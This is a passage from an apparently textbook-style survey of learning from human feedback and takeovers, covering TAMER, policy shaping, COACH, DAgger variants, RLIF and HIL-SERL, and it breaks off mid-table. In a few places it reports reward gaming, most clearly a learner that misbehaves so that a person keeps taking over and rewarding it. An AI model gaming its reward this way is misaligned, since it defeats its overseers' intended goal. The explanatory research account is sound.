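Deep TAMER still worked because it spread the credit for each press over everything between 0.2 and about 4 seconds earlier. A distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested did worse in a small comparison. It gives only about 1% of the credit to moves made more than two seconds earlier, so nearly all the credit went to frames in which the ball was already rolling.

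A wider window makes each judgement less precise. At 20 frames per second, a press in Deep TAMER applies equally to about 76 frames, of which perhaps two contain a decision that affected the score. This is tolerable in Bowling because the player has little to do while the ball rolls. In Mountain Car, a teacher who waited two seconds to see whether a move had worked would be praising whatever the car was doing about ten steps later. If the result took a minute to appear, as it might in chess, no window of this kind would help, and the learner would again face the credit-assignment problem that TAMER was meant to avoid.

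In other tasks, people do seem to judge actions before their results appear. In Mountain Car, a teacher who waited for visible progress would punish the car for backing away from the goal to gain speed, though this is often the right move. In Tetris, an experienced player can see immediately that a piece has covered a hole, long before the hole ends the game.

The 2010 experiments also offer indirect support for the idea that people were judging the action rather than how well things were going. The predicted feedback was useful for comparing actions in the same state but almost useless for comparing states. Knox and Stone point out that the teachers may instead have adjusted to the learner they were training, which ignores information about states.

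Even a teacher who looks ahead can be wrong. In Mountain Car, adding the coded reward improved the final policy, which would not have happened if the teachers' judgements had captured all the long-term effects. Knox and Stone left two cases for later work: behaviour that the teacher cannot always see and results that arrive late.

### Ten minutes with a mouse

More recent work keeps TAMER's model of the teacher but moves away from its assumption. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), people judge the learner continuously by moving a mouse up or down a scale from −1 to 1. Fifty people without special training used this method for ten minutes per game. The three games were a version of Bowling, a search for treasure in a maze, and hide-and-seek, in which the learner had to catch a moving opponent. The learner worked from images and could see only part of the maze.

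GUIDE adds the teacher's score to the game's reward at every step and trains the learner to maximise the sum. The discount factor is 0.99, so the learner, unlike TAMER, takes account of rewards far in the future. While the teacher is scoring, a neural network learns to predict the scores, and after ten minutes it takes over from the teacher.

Adding the two rewards was the weakest of the four methods in 2012. A high gamma can also make a learner go in circles for praise, though the games' scoring probably prevented that. In the two maze games, each step loses the learner 1 point and the teacher can add at most 1, so the learner can never gain by putting off the 10 points for reaching its target.

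In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the maze games, learners taught by the 15 people who scored best on a set of cognitive tests reached a success rate up to 30% higher than the same algorithm without a teacher. Averaged over all 50 teachers, GUIDE still beat the unassisted learner by a wide margin, and it beat a version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. But GUIDE also used the game's reward, which Deep TAMER did not, so this comparison doesn't show that a sliding scale is better than buttons.

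The continuous scores let Zhang and colleagues replace TAMER's credit rule with a fixed delay of two seconds in Bowling and one second in the mazes. They chose these delays by trying the system themselves and used the same ones for every teacher. Teachers with quicker reactions trained better learners in hide-and-seek, perhaps because their scores were matched more closely to the moments they were judging. Teachers who were good at mentally rotating shapes also tended to do better overall.

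The network that replaces the teacher can work well only if the teacher would give similar behaviour similar scores. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) checked this using the recordings of the same 50 people. Clips that looked nearly identical but came from different times in the session often had very different scores. They think the teachers raised their standards, rewarding any exploration at first and later expecting the learner to head for the target. This is plausible, but each clip contained only three images, so a teacher may also have been reacting to something outside the clip, such as the learner searching the same corner for the third time.

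Their solution is to compare only scores given close together in time. Ten successive scores, covering five seconds, give 45 pairs. In each pair, the clip with the higher score counts as the better one, unless the difference is under 5% of the scale. If a teacher becomes stricter over ten minutes, most of these comparisons stay the same. The network then learns from the comparisons instead of the scores, using a technique that researchers had already developed for people who compare clips directly.

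The change affected only the training after the teacher had left, which lasted 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in the maze games. With the 15 teachers who had done best on the cognitive tests, it improved on GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 teachers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt, because comparing nearby scores cannot correct for a teacher who is careless from one second to the next.

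Ji and Chen therefore also let the 50 teachers' models vote on which clip in each pair was better. Learners trained on the votes did best in every game, and in both maze games they outperformed learners trained on a reward designed by experts. They also did about as well with all 50 teachers as with the top 15. But voting requires many people to have taught the same task, so it would not help someone teaching a robot a job that only they need done.

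## Feedback as evidence about the learner's policy

TAMER learns to predict how highly the teacher would rate each action. A learner can instead treat each key press as evidence about which action is right, as the corridor learner did when praise narrowed down its 16 possible policies. This requires assumptions about how often the teacher makes mistakes and what the teacher's silence means. The learner may also need to account for its own performance, because an experiment with virtual dogs suggests that people judge the same move differently depending on how well the learner is doing.

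### Counting right and wrong

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat each key press as a label, "right" or "wrong", for the action the learner has just taken. They assume that the teacher knows the right action but that each label is correct only with probability C, the teacher's *consistency*. Let D be the number of "right" labels for an action in a given state minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is right is then

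C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

This follows from Bayes' rule if the action is as likely to be right as wrong before the teacher says anything. With C at 0.8, a single "right" label gives a probability of 0.8, and two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones give 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. If C is 0.5, the labels carry no information and the probability stays at 0.5. Only the surplus counts, so 12 "right" labels and 10 "wrong" ones also give 0.94. A teacher this inconsistent probably isn't correct 80% of the time, but the formula treats C as fixed.

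As it practises, the learner also uses the environment's reward to estimate which actions are best. Griffith and colleagues used a version of Q-learning that keeps a probability distribution for each Q-value and uses these distributions to estimate how likely each action is to be the best. The program multiplies each action's probability by the one from the feedback, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

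Suppose the corridor learner's own experience in cell 2 implies a 30% chance that going right is best and a 70% chance that going left is. The teacher has twice given the label "right" to a rightward move. If only one action can be correct, the feedback alone implies a 94% chance for going right and 6% for going left. Multiplying the two estimates for each action and rescaling the results to sum to 100% gives going right a probability of about 87%. If practice had instead made the learner 99.9% sure of going left, the same two labels would leave it going right less than 2% of the time. Feedback therefore loses influence as experience builds up, without anyone having to set the rate at which it fades.

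A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper objected that counting labels in effect turns them into values, which Griffith and colleagues said they had avoided. The objection is largely right. Many learners choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where a higher τ makes the choice more random. For such a learner, multiplying by the feedback probabilities is the same as adding τ × D × ln(C / (1 − C)) to each Q-value before choosing, which is a form of action biasing. However, policy shaping gives a way to calculate the size of this bonus from the teacher's reliability.

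Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping in a small Pac-Man game with one ghost and a small version of Frogger. The teacher was a program with a hand-made list of correct actions, so the experimenters could set how often it commented and how often it was correct. They compared policy shaping with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping in eight combinations of game and teacher quality, and policy shaping did best in six. When only 55% of the labels were correct, policy shaping did about as well as learning without a teacher, while control sharing did worse than that in both games.

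These comparisons favour policy shaping, because it was given the teacher's true consistency while the other methods kept settings tuned for a flawless teacher. Griffith and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might have done better. But the other methods' settings also had to change with the size of the game. In a larger Frogger with 33,360 states, those three methods had almost no effect, while policy shaping still helped.

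The learner's value for C can be wrong. When the teacher was correct 80% of the time and the learner assumed 55%, the feedback made hardly any difference. Assuming 100% sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a poor policy, especially when labels are rare.

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues repeated the test with 26 people. Each watched the same videos of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A learner then played 1,000 games with each person's labels, assuming a consistency of 0.7. On one board, the average score was 354 without a teacher, 372 with a program as the teacher and 413 with people. On another, the scores were 426, 444 and 462, in the same order.

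Cederborg and colleagues had expected the program to be the better teacher. But the program judged moves by a single winning policy, so it often marked moves from other winning policies as wrong, while people could approve of several good strategies. Experiments with simulated teachers may therefore underestimate people in tasks with more than one solution. However, this experiment was easier than live teaching because Pac-Man stood still after each move, so there was no doubt which action a label referred to.

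Both versions keep a separate count for every state, which is impractical when the learner may never see the same state twice. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, replaced the counts with a neural network that uses noisy labels to estimate whether an action is right. On average, their method matched or beat the methods they compared it with in simulation.

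### What silence means

The people in the Pac-Man experiment were silent after 30% of the moves, and the original policy shaping method learns nothing from silence. But if a dog trainer gives treats for good behaviour and never scolds, withholding a treat is informative. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) built a learner that takes this into account.

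In their model, the teacher judges whether the action was right, with a small probability ε of misjudging it, and then decides whether to respond. A teacher who thinks the action was right stays silent with probability μ⁺, and one who thinks it was wrong stays silent with probability μ⁻. The table shows what silence implies about the action for three kinds of teacher, assuming that ε is 0.05 and that the action was initially as likely to be right as wrong.

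| Teacher | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action | Chance the action was right, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to nearly everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% | 14% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% | 86% |

The basic method, strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), has to be told which kind of teacher it has. An extended version, I-SABL, works this out from the feedback. Once explicit praise and blame have shown which action is right in some situations, the learner can check whether the teacher tends to be silent after right actions or after wrong ones. In each situation, it then chooses the action with the highest

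α × (praises − blames) + β × silences

The weight β is positive if silence seems to mean approval and negative if it seems to mean disapproval. The program recalculates the weights and the policy in turn until the policy stops changing.

Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train a cartoon dog to chase rats away from a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog ran in one of four directions. The first study compared SABL with two learners that averaged the feedback as numbers. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, and the other two in 17% and 19%. SABL was set to ignore silence in this study, so the difference can't come from interpreting silence. Some of the difference may come from SABL counting only the last key press for each rat, which let teachers correct a mistake, while the other learners added up all the presses.

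A second study, with more experienced dog trainers, compared SABL with I-SABL. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two learned half or three-quarters of the policy about equally fast, as expected, because I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can infer what silence means.

How much a learner gains from interpreting silence depends on the teacher. In 125 of the 227 sessions in these two studies, the teacher usually praised right moves and usually ignored wrong ones. In 93, the teacher usually responded to both, and in only six did the teacher mainly punish. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) added eight studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. In the basic version with the dog, teachers in 85% of sessions usually responded to both right and wrong moves, which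 leaves little silence to interpret. The learner's appearance (dog, robot, snake or arrow) made no significant difference.

The same studies show roughly how consistent people are. About 8.5% of the volunteers' explicit responses were mistakes, compared with about 3.4% in the first Mechanical Turk study. The task was very easy, but these teachers were right far more often than the 70% of the time that Cederborg and colleagues assumed.

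A learner that misreads a teacher's silence can do worse than one that ignores it. In a simulated maze with 192 possible target policies, I-SABL needed 69 steps on average to identify the right policy from a teacher who mostly praised, while a learner that ignored silence needed 153. A learner that took this teacher's silence for approval failed in most runs because it treated every uncorrected mistake as a success.

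Cederborg and colleagues found that treating silence as approval improved learning in Pac-Man, even when they had told the teachers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. This may be due more to the videos the teachers watched than to how people use silence, because the moves shown were better than random, and labelling every move "good" also worked better than labelling every move "bad". Telling teachers that silence would count as approval lowered the average score on one board from 413 to 371.

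Language models can now look for this kind of implicit feedback in conversation. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a model reads the user's next message and decides whether it expresses approval. Its instructions list moving on to the next stage as a positive sign. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) reports that a bare rejection, though clear, was the hardest kind of feedback for a shopping assistant to learn from, because it gives no hint of what the customer would prefer.

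I-SABL assumes that a teacher's habits stay the same throughout training, but some people's habits change. One volunteer ignored mistakes throughout, but rewarded every correct response at first and only some of them later. Suppose a corridor learner has correctly inferred that its teacher mostly praises, with the probabilities in the table. Two praises for going right in cell 2 make right 361 times as likely as left to be the correct move. If the teacher is then satisfied and goes quiet, four more moves to the right without comment are enough to make left look like the better choice.

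### Judging a move by what came before

Earlier researchers had noticed that people give less feedback as training goes on, but this could have been because the teachers were getting tired. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore tested whether people would praise a move from one learner and punish the same move from another.

People recruited on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Each person was told beforehand that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog took an unnecessarily long way round them, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them. The dog then made three trips. On the first two it behaved as described, and on the third it took the long way round however it had been described. People gave feedback on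 each step on a scale from −50 to 50.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average response to the first step of the third trip | Advantage of that step |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | Zero |
| Good | −10.8 | Negative |

On average, people gave this step slight praise when it was an improvement. If they had only marked moves as right or wrong, they would have punished it in all three groups, because it isn't on the fastest route. The difference in feedback between the bad dogs and each of the other two groups was clear (p < 0.01).

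MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that the advantage is a good model of human feedback, since it measures how much better an action is than what the learner usually does. The last column of the table shows that the fit isn't perfect. When an alright dog took its usual route, the advantage was zero, yet people punished it at least as much as they punished a good dog for getting worse. Perhaps they were annoyed that it hadn't improved. The study is much stronger evidence that feedback depends on the learner's behaviour than that it follows this formula.

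Suppose the learner in the corridor goes right everywhere except in cell 2, where it sometimes turns left. The value of cell 2 depends on how often it turns left, and so do the advantages.

| How often the learner goes right in cell 2 | Value of cell 2 | Advantage of right | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.57 | −0.06 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
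| Always | 0.9 | 0 | −0.17 |

A teacher whose feedback follows the advantage praises the first right turns warmly and then gradually stops, while punishing the remaining left turns more and more severely. The teacher never has to announce that training is over. When there are more than two actions, the same teacher may praise a mediocre one while the learner is doing something worse, and punish it later. (MacGlashan and colleagues call this practice "policy shaping" too, but it has nothing to do with counting labels.)

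### Putting the teacher in the critic's place

In an actor-critic learner, such as the one that steered the ship, the critic's prediction error δ determines how the actor's policy changes. If the critic's values are accurate, δ is on average equal to the advantage of the action taken. MacGlashan and colleagues reasoned that if a person's feedback is also roughly the advantage, the learner doesn't need a critic. They called their method COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. Its basic update is

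w ← w + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

where f is the teacher's feedback, π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and the gradient shows how each parameter w affects that probability. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* describes a different method with the same abbreviation, in which the teacher's signal corrects the action itself.

Suppose the learner goes right in cell 2 with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−w)), where w is a single number that starts at zero, so at first it goes right half the time. If α is 1, praise for a right turn raises w by 0.5, and the learner then goes right 62% of the time. Blame for a left turn would have had the same effect. If the teacher says nothing, f is zero and w stays the same, so the teacher can gradually stop giving praise without undoing what the learner has learned.

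The convergence argument uses a theorem by Sutton and others about policies of this kind. Following the update leads to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the feedback f equals Q(s, a) − v(s) on average. Here Q is the Q-value under the learner's current policy, and v(s) can be any quantity that doesn't depend on the action. The advantage has this form, with v(s) equal to the value of the state. So does the advantage plus a constant, which can account for people's tendency to praise more than they blame. The learner must also visit states and choose actions according to the policy it is updating.

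No real teacher meets these conditions exactly. The teacher would have to know the learner's current policy, but can only estimate it by watching. A press of +1 or −1 also gives only the sign of the advantage, not its size. The theorem shows that COACH would work with an ideal teacher who judges each action against the learner's current behaviour, but people may be too far from this ideal for the guarantee to hold.

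### Five behaviours on a small robot

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose a movement every 33 milliseconds from its camera images. One of them trained it with a game controller that could give −1, +1 or +4. The program applied each press to the robot's action about 0.2 seconds earlier, to allow for reaction time, and to the actions before that with decreasing weight. For −1 and +1, the weight halved about every half second. For +4, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence of behaviour at once.

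The robot learned each of the five behaviours in under two minutes. Three were simple reactions to a pink ball, such as following it or backing away when it came close. To teach the robot to drive to a cylinder, the trainer used a method from animal training. Once the robot had learned to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, then gave a single +4 that reinforced everything it had done on the way. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

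TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but not the two that combined several lessons, and it tended to forget earlier lessons while learning new ones. MacGlashan and colleagues traced one such failure to fading praise. They used many rapid presses, which added up to a high rating, to teach the robot to stay still near the ball. When they later rewarded it for staying still with only a single press, TAMER treated the press as a new and much lower rating, and the robot drove off. In COACH, by contrast, any praise makes the action more likely.

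This is a weakness in TAMER when the strength of praise varies. If the teacher had given no feedback, though, TAMER would have made no update and forgotten nothing. The trial was also a demonstration rather than a fair comparison, because the trainer had helped to design COACH and deliberately used teaching methods it was designed to handle.

| Method | Praise fades into silence | The teacher sometimes presses the wrong key | The teacher is silent |
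|---|---|---|---|
| Policy shaping | The count of labels stays the same, so the learner forgets nothing | The learner discounts every label according to C, which someone must estimate | The original version ignores it |
| I-SABL | The learner may take this as disapproval if the teacher used to ignore mistakes | The learner allows for a fixed error rate | The learner infers what it means from the teacher's habits |
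| COACH | The policy stays the same | The policy moves the wrong way until other presses outweigh the mistake | Nothing changes |

The methods also differ when a teacher starts to punish an action they used to praise. Suppose a teacher praises a detour ten times because it is better than what the learner did before, then begins to punish it. Policy shaping will rate the detour as more likely wrong than right only after 11 punishments, because it models conflicting feedback as the teacher's mistakes, even though the teacher has only raised the standard.

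Zhang and colleagues report that MacGlashan and colleagues also tested the algorithms with artificial feedback, and that convergence depended critically on whether the feedback matched each algorithm's assumptions. Since teachers vary and instructions can change how they teach, Zhang and colleagues suggest building learners that infer which kind of feedback they are getting, much as I-SABL infers what a teacher's silence means.

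### From camera features to raw images

The TurtleBot relied on image features that MacGlashan and colleagues had designed by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks that work directly from images. As in Deep TAMER, most of the network learned from images of random behaviour before any teaching began.

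Deep COACH stores short stretches of behaviour, each ending when the trainer presses a key to give feedback, and learns from them repeatedly. The policy may have changed since the program recorded a stretch, so the program weights each action by how much more or less likely the policy now is to choose it.

Another change deals with a problem in the original update. If the learner already goes right in cell 2 with a probability of 99%, punishing a right turn lowers w by only 0.01, so the teacher would have to punish it many times to see an effect. Arumugam and colleagues saw the original COACH get stuck repeating one action regardless of feedback, and suspected that this was because it mapped images directly to actions. Deep COACH adds a strong reward for keeping the action probabilities close together, and the learner always takes the most likely action, so a few presses are enough to visibly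 change its behaviour. However, always taking the most likely action breaks one of the conditions of the convergence theorem, as Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge.

In a room in the video game Minecraft, Deep COACH learned to walk to a gold block in the middle and, in a separate task, to keep walking clockwise around the edge. It learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 key presses of feedback. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it needed much more feedback before its behaviour began to change. In the task of walking around the edge, it stopped often, and in some runs it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH had lapses too, but it nearly always corrected them after a few more updates.

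The teachers were two of the researchers, and there were only five runs of one task and three of the other. Feedback decreased as the Deep COACH learner improved, which fits the advantage model. But it also decreased with Deep TAMER, and a teacher who only punishes mistakes will also give less feedback as mistakes become rarer. The dog experiment is better evidence because it compared responses to the same step.

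Ji and Chen suggest that teachers raise their standards during a session, which also fits the idea that feedback depends on the learner's behaviour. A 2012 experiment by Knox and others, cited by Loftin and colleagues, is some evidence against the idea. People gave much the same feedback whether they thought they were teaching a learner or criticising a fixed performance. But they could still have been judging each move against the behaviour they had just seen, even when they didn't expect their feedback to change it.

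## Corrections and takeovers during practice

If a teacher tells a learner only that an action was wrong, the learner still has to search for the right one. A teacher who takes over the steering, or pushes a robot's arm onto a better path, shows the learner how to recover from a situation its own actions led to. Ordinary demonstrations contain few such situations, which is the main reason policies copied from them fail.

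### How small errors add up

Behavioural cloning trains a learner on the states its teacher reached, but once the learner acts alone, its own actions determine which states come next. Suppose a robot that copies a person picks a wrong action once in 1,000 steps in states like those the person visited. If it gets straight back on course each time, it will make 0.4 mistakes on average in a 400-step task. But if its first mistake takes it to a state the person never reached, it may pick a wrong action at every step from then on.

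| Steps in the task | Average mistakes if it always recovers | Average mistakes if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 |

For the robot that recovers, doubling the length of the task doubles the mistakes. For the one that doesn't, it nearly quadruples them.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general limit. If a copied policy errs with probability ε in the states the teacher visits, and the penalty at each step is at most 1, then its total penalty over T steps exceeds the teacher's by at most T²ε. The limit grows with the square of T because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil the steps that follow. For the 400-step task the limit is 160, about twice the figure in the table. This is a worst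 case, but in some tasks the penalty does grow with the square of T.

Pomerleau could generate ALVINN's recoveries in software, but in most tasks the teacher has to supply them.

### Labelling the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which collects examples in the states the learner itself reaches:

1. The teacher does the task, and the program trains a first policy to copy the recording.
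2. The learner runs the policy and makes its own mistakes.
3. The teacher gives the right action for every state the learner reached.
4. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection and goes back to step 2.

At the end, the program keeps whichever policy does best in a test.

After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, plus an amount that doesn't grow with T. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. In the corridor, a wrong turn wastes at most two moves, so u is 2. With an error rate of 0.001 over 400 steps, uTε is 0.8. DAgger helps only if the teacher could still recover from the mistake. At the edge of a cliff, one wrong step spoils everything left to do, so u can be as large as T and the limit is 160 again.

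The two limits also use different error rates. For copying, ε is the error on the teacher's states. For DAgger, it is the error of the best available policy over all the states that the successive learners reached. Those states are more varied, so a simple policy may not fit them as well.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, with a person as the teacher, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the teacher. It beat earlier methods on both. The planner can label any number of states equally well, but labeling is awkward for a person, as Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger*. In DAgger's simplest form, the learner drives while the person turns a disconnected steering wheel, and the program records what the person would have done. Without control of the car, the person can't adjust their steering by watching how the car responds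 to it.

Another form of DAgger chooses at random, with weighted odds, whether the car carries out the person's action or the learner's at each step. Because the car carries out only some of the person's movements, the steering feels delayed. Drivers tend to overcorrect, and the program records the overcorrections as the right actions. In both forms, a half-trained learner also controls the car much of the time.

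### Taking the wheel

In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the person decides when to take over. The learner drives a car until the person judges that it has got into danger. The person then takes uninterrupted control, brings the car back to safety and hands control back. The program records only what the person does during these takeovers, adds it to the earlier examples and trains the policy to copy the whole collection, without using a reward.

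Kelly and colleagues tested this by having learners weave between cars parked about every 30 metres on a two-lane road. Three learners started from the same 10,000 examples of human driving. One then learned by HG-DAgger, one by the coin-tossing form of DAgger and one from further ordinary demonstrations, with about 2,000 new examples in each of five rounds. In simulation, the HG-DAgger learner improved faster and more steadily than the others, both at staying on the road and at avoiding collisions. The DAgger learner became erratic in the later rounds, when it had control more often. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent steering delay had begun to make the person drive worse. They also trained a real car, with a safety driver and simulated obstacles.

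The takeovers also provided a warning level for the finished policy. The learner consisted of several networks, and the program recorded how much they disagreed each time the person stepped in. The warning level was the average disagreement over the last quarter of the takeovers. This method set the threshold for the learner's uncertainty from a person's behaviour, whereas an engineer had to choose the threshold for the learners that asked for advice.

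HG-DAgger assumes that the teacher notices danger in time and then drives well. It also learns nothing from the long stretches when the teacher doesn't intervene. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, also use these stretches, assuming that a teacher who leaves the learner alone finds its behaviour good enough. This has the same problem as treating silence as approval, since the teacher may have been slow to react.

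### Pushing a robot arm

A person standing next to a robot can correct it by hand. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee to a table and holds the mug higher than the person likes. Most robots that are safe to touch act like a spring, giving way when pushed and returning to their planned path when released, so the person has to keep pushing the arm down.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, whose work began with a conference paper by Bajcsy and others in 2017, treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong aim. They assume that the person has a reward function in mind:

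r = θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

As in Abbeel and Ng's method, φ is a list of known features, such as the mug's height above the table and how upright it is, and θ contains their unknown weights. The last term is the effort of pushing with force u. The person would rather avoid that effort, so if they push, they must think the improvement is worth it.

This is inverse reinforcement learning from a push instead of a full demonstration. Calculating exactly what each push implies would take too long while the arm is moving, so the program quickly adjusts its estimate of the reward weights θ and replans the rest of the movement. In simulation, this approximation did almost as well as the full calculation. Because the robot learns weights rather than a path, after a push towards one table it also moves closer to the next.

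A person pushing a robot arm with seven joints can hardly change one thing at a time. Someone who presses the mug down may also tilt it slightly, and a robot that treats every part of the push as intentional will learn that the person prefers the mug tilted. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a rule that changes only the weight of the feature, such as height or angle, most closely related to the push. The rule makes the robot less likely to learn something the person didn't intend, but someone who wants to change both height and angle has to push twice.

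In their user studies, the robot started with a wrong aim and people corrected it during the task. The robot did the task better when it learned from the pushes, and people preferred it to one that didn't. The method depends on the engineer listing the right features. If the person is steering the mug away from a laptop and no feature covers laptops, the robot will attribute the push to something else. The method also assumes that the push was deliberate. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) relaxes a further assumption, that each push can be interpreted separately.

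### The takeover as the signal

If a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, a learner that copies the driver will drive up to obstacles and brake hard. But the driver's decision to take over shows that something had already gone wrong. *RLIF* (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback; Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses that decision as its training signal. Its only reward is −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. The program stores all the actions of both the learner and the person, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that avoids takeovers.

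The teacher no longer has to perform the task well, but does have to step in at the right times. In the corridor, a learner that moves back and forth between cells 0 and 1 forever also avoids every penalty, unless the teacher treats failing to make progress as a mistake and takes over.

Luo and colleagues first used simulated teachers of varying skill. The table gives the results for the worst teachers, on a scale where 100 matches a reference expert's performance.

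| Simulated task | Teacher's own level | HG-DAgger | RLIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 10 | 29 | 64 |
| Walking on two legs | 20 | 12 | 103 |
| Hopping | 15 | 25 | 108 |

These teachers were unusual in that they acted badly but decided when to step in using a separate, often much better estimate of how good each action was. When the takeovers came at random instead, RLIF's average score on the pen task fell from 78 to 35. Its lead also shrank with good teachers. On the walking task with the best teacher, RLIF scored 109, while a version of HG-DAgger with frequent random takeovers scored 113.

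The combination is plausible because people can often recognise a mistake that they couldn't correct well, and two tests with a human teacher and a real robot arm support it. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres to spare, and succeeded every time after 20 minutes, including pauses and resets. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success, without anyone having to write a reward function for a neatly unfolded cloth.

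*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested rewarding the person's actions during a takeover, with +1 for every step under human control. The learner learned nothing useful, because the best policy was to misbehave so that the person would keep taking over.

One method sets Q-values directly instead of giving rewards. At each step of a takeover, the program records the person's action and the one the learner would have taken. It trains the network to give the first a value of +1 and the second −1. The usual Q-learning update, with a reward of zero, then spreads these values to the other steps.

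Suppose a takeover in cell 2 of the corridor raises the value of going right there to 0.5. With gamma at 0.9, the update pulls the value of going right towards 0.45 in cell 1 and about 0.41 in cell 0, where the teacher never stepped in. But it also pulls the value of turning back from cell 3 towards 0.45, while finishing has a value of 0, so the learner will turn back just before the goal until the teacher takes over there too.

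In a driving simulator, a person controlled the car for 14,600 of 40,000 steps, and the learner then completed 86% of test drives on its own. With HG-DAgger, a person controlled the car for 39,000 steps and the learner completed under 5%. A standard reinforcement learner with a coded reward reached 70% after a million steps, but crashed about 1,740 times in training, compared with 77 for the taught learner. Without spreading values, the taught learner's success rate fell to 22%. Because people's time was limited, Peng and colleagues repeated the other human-taught methods less often, so the differences among human-taught methods are less certain than the difference from unassisted learning.

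Adding the simulator's own reward brought no improvement. Random exploration made things much worse, because people found a jittery car tiring to supervise and hard to rescue. In a second simulator, random exploration reduced success from 73% to 20%. Unlike RLIF, the method assumes that the person always demonstrates good actions, and poor actions impair learning.

With all these methods, the person has to foresee trouble. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, had the program draw the car's predicted path on the screen, so that the person can step in before the car reaches the danger. An early takeover, however, produces examples only from safe states. The program therefore assumes that the person would also prefer the same correction in the next L predicted states, and stores each as a comparison between the person's action a⁺ and the learner's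 action a⁻. The policy then learns to reduce

−log σ( β log π(a⁺ | s) − β log π(a⁻ | s) )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. With β at 1, a policy that chooses the person's action 20% of the time and its own 80% has a loss of 1.61. If it reverses the two, the loss falls to 0.22. The policy also copies the person's actions in the states where the takeover really happened.

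A longer L covers more of the dangerous states, but more of the assumed preferences are wrong. If the person steers left to avoid a parked van, steering left is still correct a few metres further on, but past the van it leads off the road. Cai and colleagues proved a limit on the learner's shortfall that reflects this tradeoff. In simulated driving and robot tasks, their learner needed fewer demonstrations and less monitoring than one trained by proxy value propagation.

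### Two hours with a robot arm

The robot systems with the best results keep a separate signal for success and use takeovers to help the learner succeed. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, HIL-SERL.

For each task, a person first steers the arm through successes and failures for about five minutes. The program trains a classifier on the resulting images to recognise success, usually with over 95% accuracy, and uses its output as the reward. The person then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises, and the person takes over with a three-dimensional mouse when it gets stuck.

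The program keeps one store for demonstrations and another for practice, and draws half of every training batch from each store. The person's corrections go into both stores, while the robot's own actions go only into the practice store. Corrections therefore appear in training more often than their number would suggest, but the learner evaluates them by the reward and can improve on them.

Luo and colleagues compared this method with HG-DAgger, giving both the same number of attempts and roughly the same number of corrections. They tested each policy 100 times. The table shows six of the tasks.

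| Task | Training time | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds needed, HG-DAgger | Seconds needed, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
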